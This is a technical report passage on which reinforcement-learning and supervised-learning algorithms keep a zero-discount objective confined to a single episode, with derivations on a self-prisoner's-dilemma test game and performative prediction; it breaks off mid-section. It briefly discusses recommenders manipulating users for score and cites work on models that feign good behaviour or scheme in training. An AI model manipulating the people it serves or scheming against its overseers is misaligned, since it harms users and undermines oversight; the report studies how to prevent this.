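# Which learning algorithms keep a zero-discount objective confined to one episode

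## The question and the test game

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. The agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The agent then receives a number, called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state, which may depend on the action. The agent's policy gives the probability of picking each available action in each state. Learning means changing the policy so that the agent receives more reward.

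"More reward" needs a time span. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the quantity to maximize, the return, as a weighted sum of the rewards that follow an action:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps late counts for 8.1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The chapter's word for an agent with this objective is "myopic".

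Many tasks also break up into episodes, such as games of chess or trips through a maze. In the textbook definition, an episode ends with a reset, and the next one begins independently of how the last one ended. Because nothing in one episode affects another, the chapter can leave the episode number out of its notation almost everywhere.

When γ is set to 0, every time step is a separate episode under the objective. But the environment doesn't reset between steps, so each action still affects the next state and often the reward available there. Whether the learned behaviour takes these effects into account depends on the learning algorithm.

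*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training might produce AI systems that feign good behaviour, distinguishes the "intuitive episode" from the "incentivized episode". The intuitive episode is whatever natural unit the designer chooses to call an episode, such as one game or one conversation. The incentivized episode is the span of time that training actually punishes a model for failing to optimize over. If training runs from January to July, that span can't exceed six months, because no update responded to anything later, but it may be much shorter. The two episodes need not match. Below, "episode" means the period whose reward the designer wants the learner to optimize, and the question is which algorithms keep the learner's objective confined to that period.

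### Why a designer might want a short-sighted learner

Short-sightedness is a fault in many tasks, but it can be desirable in systems that can raise their score by changing the people or data they work on.

Suppose the designers of a news recommender score it on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, but also by making users easier to predict, for instance by driving away those who click erratically. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use this example in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own behaviour. They accept some of these changes, such as when a collision-warning system changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose. They object when the change raises the score in a way the designers didn't intend.

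One remedy is a reward that penalizes manipulation, but the designers then have to foresee every form of it and set a penalty for each. A zero-discount objective looks much simpler. Changing users increases reward only at later steps, so a learner that counts only the present step's reward has no incentive to change them in any way. Users may still change as a side effect. Krueger and colleagues often prefer that to a learner with an incentive to keep people's preferences fixed, since people also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument.

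The same reasoning appears in work on more capable systems. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on agents with a discount rate of zero, considers an agent that imitates a human. If it cares only about imitating well now, it would never give the human a simple plan today to make the human easier to imitate tomorrow. More recently, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method based on myopic optimization to stop agents from learning unwanted multi-step plans that earn high reward.

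All of this assumes that a learner with a zero-discount objective really does ignore later steps.

### The 2019 question

The assumption came up on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what their designers intend. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) described a question-answering system that learns from examples with known answers. One of the open problems Dai listed was that training might not produce a model that minimizes only its error on the current episode.

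In the comments, a reader called Ofer proposed a thought experiment about a learning algorithm that checks, at the end of each episode, whether the model reached that episode's goal. If the model failed, the algorithm replaces all its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) with random ones; otherwise it leaves the model unchanged. Each decision depends only on the episode just finished. Yet if the algorithm runs for long enough, it should end up with a model that reaches the goal in every later episode, provided such a model exists. This is because a model that hurts its own chances in future episodes will eventually fail one and be replaced.

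Wei Dai replied that online gradient descent seemed different. After each episode, it makes a small change to the parameters to reduce the error on that episode, so it should move away from parameters that perform worse in the current episode in order to perform better in later ones. Ofer agreed but thought his argument still applied to evolutionary algorithms. Wei Dai then asked the general question of which kinds of learning algorithm produce "episodic optimizers" and which produce "cross-episodic optimizers".

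Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used "episodic" for algorithms that optimize performance within an episode while treating its starting conditions as fixed. Ofer's algorithm isn't episodic by that standard. Wei Dai found this far from obvious, since the algorithm looks only at the current episode, and asked how to tell without running it. Christiano knew of no mechanical test. He suggested asking whether a given property makes a policy more likely to come out of the algorithm. The property here is raising reward in future episodes. It clearly does so for Ofer's algorithm, because any policy that lasts must have it. Christiano saw no obvious mechanism that would favor such policies in ordinary reinforcement learning, but he granted that it isn't obvious there is none until someone proves that the algorithm converges to optimizing each episode's reward.

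Christiano wrote that this had been proved for most algorithms in use, which are known to "converge or roughly converge to optimizing per-episode rewards". He added that in most cases it is fairly clear that the "outer optimizer", meaning the training procedure rather than any process inside the trained model, does not optimize across episode boundaries.

This claim comes from a forum comment that cites no proofs, and the words "most" and "roughly" leave a lot of room for exceptions. Q-learning is a standard method, yet some Q-learners with γ = 0 learn to give up reward now for reward later. The claim therefore needs checking one algorithm at a time, preferably on a problem small enough that the right answer is indisputable.

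### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

Krueger and colleagues built such a problem from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the test game, the other player is the agent itself one step earlier.

The state at each step is the agent's previous action. The agent cannot observe it, and a coin toss sets the state for the opening step. The reward starts from −1/2. It goes up by 1 if the previous action was to cooperate, and down by 1/2 if the current action is to cooperate:

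reward = 1 × [cooperated last step] − 1/2 × [cooperates now] − 1/2

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. That gives four possible rewards.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last step** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last step** | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by 1/2 (compare the entries in either row) and lowers the next reward by 1 (compare the entries in either column). An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2. If a cooperating agent defects just once, its next two rewards are 1/2 and −1 instead of 0 and 0. Over a long run, an agent that cooperates in a fraction *p* of its steps averages (*p* − 1)/2 per step, so more cooperation always means more total reward.

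Cooperating at one step changes the discounted return by γ − 1/2, where γ is the discount factor, because it loses 1/2 immediately and gains 1 later, weighted by γ. Cooperation therefore raises the return when γ is above 1/2 and lowers it when γ = 0. The only correct policy under the zero-discount objective is to defect every time, and a learner fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

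Cooperation in this game corresponds to the news recommender making worse predictions today to get more predictable readers next month. A designer who chose γ = 0 to rule that out wants the learner to defect, because a learner that defects isn't giving up reward now to improve its future inputs. The names are confusing because "cooperate" sounds like the good outcome, and cooperation does produce more total reward.

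Since the agent can't see the state, its policy is a single number, the probability of defecting. It can't reward or punish its past self, so any cooperation must come from how the algorithm adjusts that number (or the estimates behind it) rather than from an elaborate strategy. The effect of cooperating on immediate reward is also adjustable. Krueger and colleagues call it β and set it to −1/2 in their main experiments. At β = 0 cooperating doesn't change immediate reward, and when β is above 0, cooperating increases it, so immediate and long-term reward no longer conflict. They ran those versions as baselines, to separate a real bias towards later reward from randomness and poor optimization.

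*Scheming AIs* and *Open Problems with Myopia* use the same structure with higher stakes. In the first, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 for itself and giving 10 to the next day's agent. In the second, pressing a button pays 1 in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. The later amount makes no difference to a zero-discount objective, so the right answers are still to take the 1 and to press the button. But if an algorithm lets later reward affect its learning, the amount may matter, and a return of 2 for 1 is a much weaker incentive than 10 for 1.

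### Present, hidden, revealed, pursued

Krueger and colleagues use four terms to describe incentives in this game. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour at a rate above chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner has *pursued* the incentive if it performs the behaviour.

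In the test game, every learner has an incentive to cooperate because the payoffs create one, but the algorithm determines whether that incentive is hidden. The same is true of the news recommender. If some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive the rest away. A myopic algorithm may hide this incentive, and adding selection among several learners, as in population-based training, may reveal it again even if the reward is unchanged. Hiding an incentive is therefore weaker than removing it. Machine-learning practitioners similarly hide an incentive when they withhold test data from a model. The model would still score higher by fitting those data, but it has no access to them.

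The difference between a revealed incentive and a pursued one matters when interpreting experiments. If a recommender never drives users away, the incentive to do so may be hidden from it, or the incentive may be revealed but the task too difficult, or the recommender may have learned other ways of scoring well instead. These explanations are hard to tell apart in a large system. The test game has only two actions and almost nothing to learn, which rules out difficulty, so a learner that keeps defecting is good evidence that its algorithm hides the incentive in this game. It is weaker evidence about the same algorithm in a large network, where many situations share the same parameters.

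### Three senses of "confined"

The claim that training stays within the episode can mean three things, and they come apart.

The claim that an algorithm keeps the objective confined to one episode can be about the update, which is the change the algorithm makes to the parameters after each episode. An update is confined if its expected direction does not depend on how the current action affects later episodes. One can check this from the update formula.

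It can also be a claim about where learning ends up, which in the test game means whether the learner settles on defection. A rule that judges each episode on its own doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose Ofer's algorithm is run on the test game, with a reward of 0 or more counted as reaching the goal. A policy that always defects can succeed once, right after a cooperative move, but it gets −1/2 on the next step and the algorithm erases it. A policy that always cooperates gets 0 at every step after its first cooperative move and is never erased, so learning ends in permanent cooperation even though the algorithm judges each step separately.

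Or it can be a claim about what the trained model aims at, if it aims at anything. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes. The model might come to want as many gold coins as possible over all time, and training would not favour the shorter goal as long as both earned the same reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a similar, well-known agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motivation, including scheming, that can all produce maximally fit behaviour under selection, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what a model aims at.

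Conversely, a model that cares only about the present episode might still leave the button in *Open Problems with Myopia* alone, if it thinks that its predecessor reasons just as it does and so has spared it the loss of 10. The essay therefore distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and holds that the training may produce the cognition but doesn't ensure it. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, drew a related distinction in the thread under Wei Dai's post. He attributed far-sightedness to the training objective when a procedure such as population-based training explicitly rewards performance across episodes, and to the kind of model that training tends to find when ordinary training produces a far-sighted model anyway.

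The rest of this report covers updates and settled behaviour first, because derivations and small experiments can largely answer the questions about both. It covers the aims of trained models last.

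## Policy gradient: the update holds the state distribution fixed

Policy gradient methods estimate how expected reward changes with the policy's parameters, then move the parameters in the direction that raises it. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in 1992 and Krueger and colleagues used as their baseline learner in the test game. At γ = 0, its update is confined to the current step, but some common additions to the method remove this limit.

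### REINFORCE step by step

Baxter and Bartlett (2011), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, give the standard derivation. Let π(a) be the probability that the policy picks action a, and r(a) the reward for it. The expected reward is the sum of π(a)r(a) over all actions. Its derivative with respect to a parameter θ is the sum of π′(a)r(a), which the agent can't compute because it doesn't know the reward for every action. But multiplying and dividing each term by π(a) gives

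Σ π(a) × r(a) × π′(a)/π(a)

This is an average over the actions the agent takes, so a single sampled action gives an unbiased estimate of it. The ratio π′(a)/π(a), called the score, is positive if raising θ makes the action more likely and negative if it makes the action less likely.

At each step, the agent samples an action from its current policy and receives a reward. The algorithm multiplies the reward by the score of that action and a learning rate, then adds the result to θ. When an episode has several steps, the return from that action onwards replaces the single reward.

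In the test game, a sigmoid function turns the policy's one parameter, θ, into the probability of defecting. The algebra is easier to follow with the mirror image, in which θ sets the probability of cooperating, p. The score is then 1 − p for cooperating and −p for defecting. Leaving out the learning rate, the expected change in θ is

p(1 − p) × r(cooperate) − (1 − p)p × r(defect) = p(1 − p) × [r(cooperate) − r(defect)]

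The bracket is 0 − 1/2 if the agent cooperated last step and −1 + 1/2 if it defected. Both equal −1/2, so the expected change is −(1/2)p(1 − p) in either state. The update therefore moves toward defection on average for every p between 0 and 1.

### Two derivatives of the same reward

The test game's long-run average reward is (p − 1)/2, so it increases with p at a rate of 1/2. REINFORCE estimates the slope of expected reward, yet its updates decrease p.

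The discrepancy arises because the policy affects the reward in two places. Let q be the share of steps on which the previous action was to cooperate. The average reward is then

q − p/2 − 1/2

In the long run q equals p, since the same policy chose the previous action. If q moves along with p, the slope is 1 − 1/2 = +1/2. If q stays fixed, the slope is −1/2, and this is the slope that REINFORCE follows at γ = 0. (Since p itself changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p), a slope of −1/2 in p is the same thing as the expected change derived above.)

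A stop-gradient treats a quantity that depends on the parameters as a constant when taking the derivative. Automatic differentiation software provides it as a built-in operation, which *Storchastic* (2021) defines as leaving the value of its argument unchanged and setting its derivative to zero. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by writing the objective with two copies of the parameters, differentiating with respect to only one copy, and evaluating the result with both copies equal. In the test game, p is the copy that REINFORCE differentiates and q is the copy that it doesn't. The stop-gradient on q accounts for the whole difference between −1/2 and +1/2 by removing the 1 that cooperating earns a step later.

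This stop-gradient is implicit in the update. The environment returns the reward as a plain number, and at γ = 0 the algorithm multiplies it only by the score of the action just taken, not by the score of the previous action, even though that action helped produce the reward.

Policy gradients generally account for how actions affect later states. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the formula in the policy gradient theorem, on which these methods rest, as free of the derivative of the state distribution. But the formula multiplies each score by the action's value, the expected discounted reward from that action onwards, which includes whatever the action earns by changing later states. Setting γ = 0 reduces this value to the immediate reward. For other discount factors, the expected change in the test game is (γ − 1/2)p(1 − p), which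 favors cooperation once γ exceeds 1/2, as the discounted return does.

Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, proves the general version. The derivative of total undiscounted reward is the sum of two parts. The first comes from changes in the states' discounted values with the state distribution held fixed, and the second comes from changes in the distribution with the values held fixed. The common discounted update contains only the first part, and the size of the missing part is at most a constant times 1 − γ. In the test game at γ = 0, the missing part is the difference in value between the two states, which is 1. Nota treats it as an error and shows how to remove it by raising γ slowly towards 1 during training. A designer who wants a myopic learner instead needs to keep that part out of the update.

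### Why correlation with past actions does no harm

While the agent is in a cooperative phase, most of its steps follow a cooperative move, so its rewards are higher. An algorithm that compared the average reward of the two actions over all of training might therefore favour cooperation. REINFORCE avoids this mistake because the result above holds separately for each state and each value of p. The table gives the changes in θ at p = 0.9, again without the learning rate.

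| | If it cooperates (probability 0.9) | If it defects (probability 0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated last step** | 0 | −0.45 | −0.045 |
| **Defected last step** | −0.10 | +0.45 | −0.045 |

One entry has the wrong sign. When the agent defects twice in a row, its reward of −1/2 makes defection less likely. But cooperating in that state would have earned it an even lower reward, and the average update is the same as in the other row.

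The previous action adds the same amount to the reward whatever the agent does now. That amount multiplies the average score, which is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. For the same reason, practitioners can subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce noise, and Baxter and Bartlett note that this doesn't change the expected estimate. The baseline may depend on the state or on anything in the past, as long as the current action doesn't affect it.

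An average over a batch of consecutive steps breaks that condition, because it includes the next reward, which the current action affects. In a batch of n steps, subtracting the batch average changes the expected update for every action but the last to −(1/2)(1 + 1/n)p(1 − p). In this game, the change happens to push harder towards defection, so the test wouldn't detect that later reward affects the update.

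If θ follows the average update exactly, it falls at every step. The update isn't zero at any finite value of θ, so θ can't level off as long as the learning rates don't shrink too fast, and p goes to 0. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) uses this argument for two examples of its own.

Real updates are noisy, so the experiment is still useful. Krueger and colleagues drew the starting parameter from a standard normal distribution and the learning rate from between 0.01 and 1, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Plain REINFORCE at γ = 0 passed the test and almost never revealed the incentive to cooperate. Such runs need to be long enough, however, because a slow learner can cooperate for a long time without any influence from later reward. Under the average update, going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.1 takes about 27 steps at a learning rate of 1 but about 2,700 at 0.01.

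### How later reward gets back in

At γ = 0, each reward multiplies only the score of the action taken on the same step. Real training pipelines add other components to this rule, and several common ones let a later reward affect the weight on an earlier action's score.

The clearest case is a return that runs past the end of the episode. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, compares two ways of training a language model when each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own reward. The first multiplies every token's score by the total reward of the whole sequence, and the second multiplies it only by the rewards from that token onwards. Jang points out that including past rewards only adds noise, because they don't depend on the current action. Later rewards do depend on it, so if a programmer packs n steps of the test game into one sequence and uses the total, every action except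 the last gets credit for the next reward. Each of those actions then contributes +(1/2)p(1 − p), while the last still contributes −(1/2)p(1 − p). With two steps the contributions cancel, and with three or more the update favours cooperation.

The same leak can come from an eligibility trace, a running sum of past scores that some implementations multiply by each new reward. Baxter and Bartlett's version of REINFORCE resets the trace to zero when an episode ends. For tasks without a clear endpoint, they analyse another method, GPOMDP, which never resets the trace but shrinks it at each step by a constant factor, here called λ. In the test game, GPOMDP's expected update is (λ − 1/2)p(1 − p), so a λ above 1/2 produces cooperation even though each reward enters the calculation only once and γ is unchanged. As λ approaches 1, the update approaches the full derivative of average reward, consistent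 with their theorem. *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) states that the remaining bias, which keeps the learner myopic, is proportional to 1 − λ.

A critic, a second learned function that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state, can also carry reward across the episode boundary. Many methods replace the rest of the return with the critic's estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. With γ = 0 throughout, this estimate has zero weight. Reward from later episodes can affect the update if the estimate has its own nonzero discount factor, or if episodes last several steps and the code doesn't set the next state's value to zero at the boundary. If the estimate has weight g and the critic can observe the state, the expected update in the test game is (g − 1/2)p(1 − p), because the state after cooperating is worth 1 more than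 the state after defecting. A critic that can't distinguish the two states gives them the same value, so it adds nothing to the update on average.

A stop-gradient on the bootstrapped estimate, which programmers routinely use when training a critic, does not fix this. It only blocks the derivative, so the estimate still enters the update, including the later reward it contains.

A less obvious problem arises when a programmer stores past steps to reuse them and trains on them after the policy has changed. If the old policy cooperated with probability m and the current one cooperates with probability p, the average score under the current policy is m − p instead of zero, and the previous action's contribution to the reward no longer cancels. Suppose half the stored steps come from a period with m = 0.9, half come from a period with m = 0.1, and p is now 0.5. In the cooperative period, the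 reward for defecting averages +0.4, because most steps follow cooperation, and the average score is also +0.4. In the other period both are −0.4, so the product is +0.16 in each period. The immediate reward lost by cooperating contributes −0.125 on average, so the net update is +0.035, toward cooperation, whereas fresh data would have given −0.125.

The update favours cooperation here because cooperative periods were also periods of high reward, not because any single action gets credit for the reward that follows it. The same correlation was harmless with fresh data.

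The remedy is to multiply each stored step's contribution by an action ratio, the probability of its action under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. This brings the expected update back to −(1/2)p(1 − p) in each state. The exact correction for total reward also multiplies by a state ratio, which compares how often the two policies reach the state (*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, 2026). *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) notes that PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, replaces the state ratio with 1, as do its relatives TRPO and CPI.

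Omitting that term is safe for a myopic learner in the test game. Including a state ratio that the code treats as a constant would also be safe, since it only changes the weight of two states whose updates both favour defection. But if the code differentiates through the ratio, the missing term returns, because the ratio for "cooperated last step" grows with p. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* is meant to account for later states, since it deals with long language-model tasks whose steps all belong to one episode. The same code would leak if its history crossed an episode boundary.

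Later reward can also affect training if gradients flow through the agent's memory or if an outer loop runs REINFORCE over many steps, even when the update described here is unchanged.

### Environments of many steps

Nota and Thomas study environments in which the agent takes many steps from a starting state to a terminal one. They call the whole sequence an episode. Here it is called a run, because at γ = 0 every step is an episode.

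The exact gradient of the discounted return multiplies the contribution of step t of a run by γᵗ (counting from zero), in addition to the discounting inside the action's value. At γ = 0, this factor is 1 for the first step and 0 for all others, so a learner following the exact gradient would learn only from the first step of each run.

Practitioners almost never include the factor. Nota and Thomas reviewed all eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library, and found that all of them omitted it and that only one of the eight accompanying papers acknowledged this. *Policy Optimization Algorithms in a Unified Framework* (2025) classes implementations without the factor as incorrect, but omitting it is the right choice for a designer who wants every step to count as its own episode.

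Because the common update holds the state distribution fixed, it need not be the gradient of any function. Nota and Thomas prove this for every γ below 1 with a small example. In the starting state, one action leads to a second state and the other ends the episode. The only reward is 1, for the right choice in the second state. Each state has its own parameter, θ₁ for the starting state and θ₂ for the second.

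At γ = 0, θ₁ never changes, because no action in the starting state brings an immediate reward. But θ₁ determines how often the agent reaches the later state, and so how fast θ₂ changes. If the update were the gradient of a smooth function, the effect of θ₁ on the update to θ₂ would have to equal the effect of θ₂ on the update to θ₁. In the example, the first effect is positive and the second is zero, so the update is not the gradient of any smooth function.

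An update of this kind doesn't perform gradient ascent on any fixed measure of performance. Shen and colleagues warn that such updates can in principle cycle forever. Having a loss function in the code doesn't guarantee otherwise. *Smooth markets* (2020) points out that any smooth field of update directions is the gradient of some function once stop-gradients are allowed. The test game is an exception because it has only one parameter, and its update is the derivative of −p/2. According to the current text, revised in October 2026, the theorem also doesn't cover replayed data, the temporary objectives that PPO builds from a fixed batch, or single-step runs, where dropping the factor changes nothing.

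This complicates Christiano's claim that most algorithms in use provably optimize per-episode reward, at least roughly. In an environment of many steps, a proof can't simply rely on the update climbing that reward. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a different proof for one important case. It shows that the common update still reaches the best discounted return if the policy has separate parameters for every state. The proof assumes exact expected updates, a chance of starting in any state and, for tasks that never end, that every policy keeps visiting every state. The result covers γ = 0, where the best policy takes the highest immediate reward in each state. The test game violates the last assumption, because an agent that always defects never returns to the state that follows cooperation, but the direct calculation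 above doesn't need that assumption.

It matters whether each state has its own policy parameters. Nota and Thomas give another example at γ = 0 in which a single parameter sets the policy in every state. In the starting state, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives −1. In the next state, A gives −2 and leads to a reward of 100, while B gives 2 and leads to −100. The total reward is 99 for always choosing A and −99 for always choosing B. A is also better on the first step, the only step that counts in the textbook γ = 0 objective. Yet the update drives the policy to B, the worst possible result for both total reward and the textbook objective, because B's immediate advantage of 4 in the next state outweighs A's advantage of 2 at the start.

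Nota and Thomas present this as a failure, and it is one for someone who wants either of those objectives. But the update uses no later reward, so the swing of 200 that follows doesn't affect it. With the visits to each state held fixed, B does earn more immediate reward over the run. If every step is an episode, this is the behaviour the designer asked for. The example does show how much total reward a confined update can lose, and that when states share a parameter, the immediate rewards in one can determine what the agent does in another. Nota and Thomas add that such sharing is common in practice, since it arises whenever an agent can't fully observe its state or uses function approximation.

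## Supervised learning when predictions change later data

In supervised learning, a model makes a prediction, and the algorithm changes the parameters to reduce a loss function, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the true outcome. A reinforcement learner receives a reward only for the action it took, but a supervised learning algorithm is given the true outcome, so it can calculate how any other prediction would have scored against that outcome. The usual training methods hold the data fixed when they make this calculation, even if the model's predictions have influenced those data.

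### Data that the model can't influence

Most theory of supervised learning assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one comes from the same distribution regardless of earlier examples or the model's earlier predictions. Under this assumption, each prediction affects only the loss on its own example, so a bad prediction now can't make later examples easier. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to change later data is absent, not just hidden.

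The assumption that predictions don't affect later data fails once people act on them. A bank that expects a loan applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The feedback can also run through the training process. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay on why AI systems might come to care about more than the current episode, describes a hypothetical language model whose performance determines which documents it sees later. Each document corresponds to an episode. The model might lower its total loss by doing badly at first to get easier documents later.

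Practitioners often avoid the problem by training offline, on data collected in advance. Krueger and colleagues consider this potentially brittle if nobody realizes that offline training is what hides the incentive. For instance, a team that retrains its model every month on fresh user data restores the feedback between training runs.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use the bank example in *Performative Prediction*, which gave this subject its standard framework. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The framework assumes that deploying a given model always produces data from the same distribution, no matter when or how often it is deployed. Let L(θ, d) be the average loss of model θ on the data that come from deploying model d. The performative risk of θ is L(θ, θ), its average loss on the data that its own deployment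 produces.

A model is performatively optimal if it minimizes this risk when both copies of the parameters change together. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the stable model produces. Checking for stability means holding d fixed and varying only θ, which amounts to a stop-gradient on the data. Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model.

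A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a forecaster publishes a single number, ŷ. People react to it, and later outcomes have mean 1 + 0.5ŷ and variance 5 − ŷ, so a higher forecast makes outcomes both higher and easier to predict. The average squared loss is the squared gap between the forecast and the mean, plus the variance. If d is the published forecast that people reacted to, then

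L(ŷ, d) = (1 + 0.5d − ŷ)² + 5 − d

| Published forecast | Mean of outcomes | Variance | Loss | Forecast after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 4.25 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Retraining on the latest data always gives the mean of those data, because ŷ appears only in the squared term. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, settling at 2, where the loss is 3. The performative risk is 0.25ŷ² − 2ŷ + 6, which is lowest at ŷ = 4, where the loss is 2. A forecast of 4 is too high by 1, which adds 1 to the loss, but the variance is 2 lower than at the stable point.

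A learner that starts at 4 moves away from it, because predicting 3 on the data that follow a forecast of 4 would cut the loss from 2 to 1. But once the learner publishes 3, the variance rises and the loss is 2.25. Further retraining raises the loss towards 3. The long-run result is worse than staying at 4, as with defection in the test game.

Retraining does influence people. Settling at a forecast of 2 rather than 0 raises the mean outcome by 1 and lowers the variance by 2. But the lower variance doesn't affect how the learner reaches 2. If the variance were 5 + ŷ instead, retraining would still settle at 2, now with a loss of 7. The forecast that minimizes the performative risk would change from 4 to 0, with a loss of 6. Reversing a shift's effect on the loss in this way can distinguish a learner that selects the shift because it lowers the loss from one that causes the shift as a side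 effect.

### When retraining settles down

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters. Movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must shift to turn one distribution into the other. The constant γ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss and must be above zero (strong convexity), and β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the parameters or data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

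For squared loss on one number, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the example, the retrained forecast depends only on the mean, which moves by 0.5 per unit of forecast, so each round halves the forecast's distance from the stable point, 2. If the mean were 1 + 1.5ŷ, each round would increase the distance from the new stable point by half.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), which studies how to measure uncertainty once retraining has settled, notes that convergence slows as the factor approaches 1. At 0.95, halving the distance can take 14 rounds. Convergence is complete only in the limit. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) says that in practice one therefore stops when the updates fall below a chosen threshold.

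Sometimes no stable model exists. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a forecast between 0 and 1 where the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. With repeated retraining, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gets around this by changing the procedure. It treats retraining as follow-the-leader, a classical algorithm that picks the model with the lowest total loss on all data so far. The learner then randomizes over the models this produces, so the result is a random mixture instead of a single model. For strongly convex losses, this mixture approaches stability with a finite amount of data and no assumptions about how the data respond to the model. In the alternating example, follow-the-leader forecasts the average of all past outcomes, which tends to 1/2.

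Stability alone is a poor guide to how far a short-sighted learner's loss is above the optimum. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. When predictions have little influence on the data (small ε), stable and optimal points nearly coincide, so the final model is poor evidence of whether the training method took that influence into account.

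### The missing part of the slope

Full retraining is expensive, so a learner may take one small gradient step per round instead. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated gradient descent and prove that it also converges to a stable point, under a stricter condition on ε. In the forecasting example, the slope of the performative risk has two parts:

(ŷ − 2) + (−0.5ŷ)

The first part of the slope is the effect of changing the forecast while the data stay fixed, and the second is the effect of the changing data. Repeated gradient descent uses only the first part and stops at 2, while the full slope reaches zero at 4. As in REINFORCE, the stop-gradient is implicit, because the outcomes enter the calculation as plain numbers.

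*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduced performative gradient descent, which estimates the second part and adds it back. The algorithm starts with a few rounds of repeated gradient descent and records a summary of the data after each one, such as the mean. It divides the changes in the summary by the changes in the parameters to estimate how the data respond. In the example, publishing 1 and then 1.5 raises the mean by 0.25 and lowers the variance by 0.5, giving rates of 0.5 and −1. The algorithm needs only these rates to calculate the second part. The method must assume the general form of the data distribution, so that a few numbers can describe it.

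In a simulated pricing problem with five goods, demand fell as prices rose. Repeated gradient descent settled on prices that did not maximize revenue. Performative gradient descent followed the same path in the first rounds, then reversed direction and reached the revenue-maximizing prices. It also had about 9% lower loss in a simulation of spammers adapting to a filter, and less than a tenth of the loss in a regression problem whose stable and optimal points were far apart.

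Izzo and colleagues aim for the lowest loss after deployment, so they regard a stable point that isn't optimal as a failure. A designer who wants a forecaster not to steer its audience would prefer the stable point. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), a follow-up by Izzo and colleagues, handles populations that adapt slowly, where the data depend on both the current model and the state in which earlier models left the population. This is close to the test game, where the previous action is the state. The new algorithm includes these carried-over effects in the loss it minimizes.

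A learner can also reach the optimum without estimating any slope. It can publish the forecasts 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, measure the loss each time and keep the one with the lowest loss, which is 4. This procedure needs no information about why the loss fell. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites several methods of this kind, including derivative-free and bandit algorithms, in its summary of work on performative optimality. These methods optimize across deployments by design. The loss function is the same as before, so a designer can't tell from it alone whether training will end at 2 or at 4.

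### The supervised version of the test

Krueger and colleagues also built a supervised counterpart to the test game. The model gets no inputs and predicts two numbers at each step. Both targets come from normal distributions with mean 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But one of the predictions also controls the variance of the other target on the next step. If that prediction is above 0.5, the variance is 0 and the other target is perfectly predictable. Otherwise the variance is σ². The target for the controlling prediction always has variance 1.

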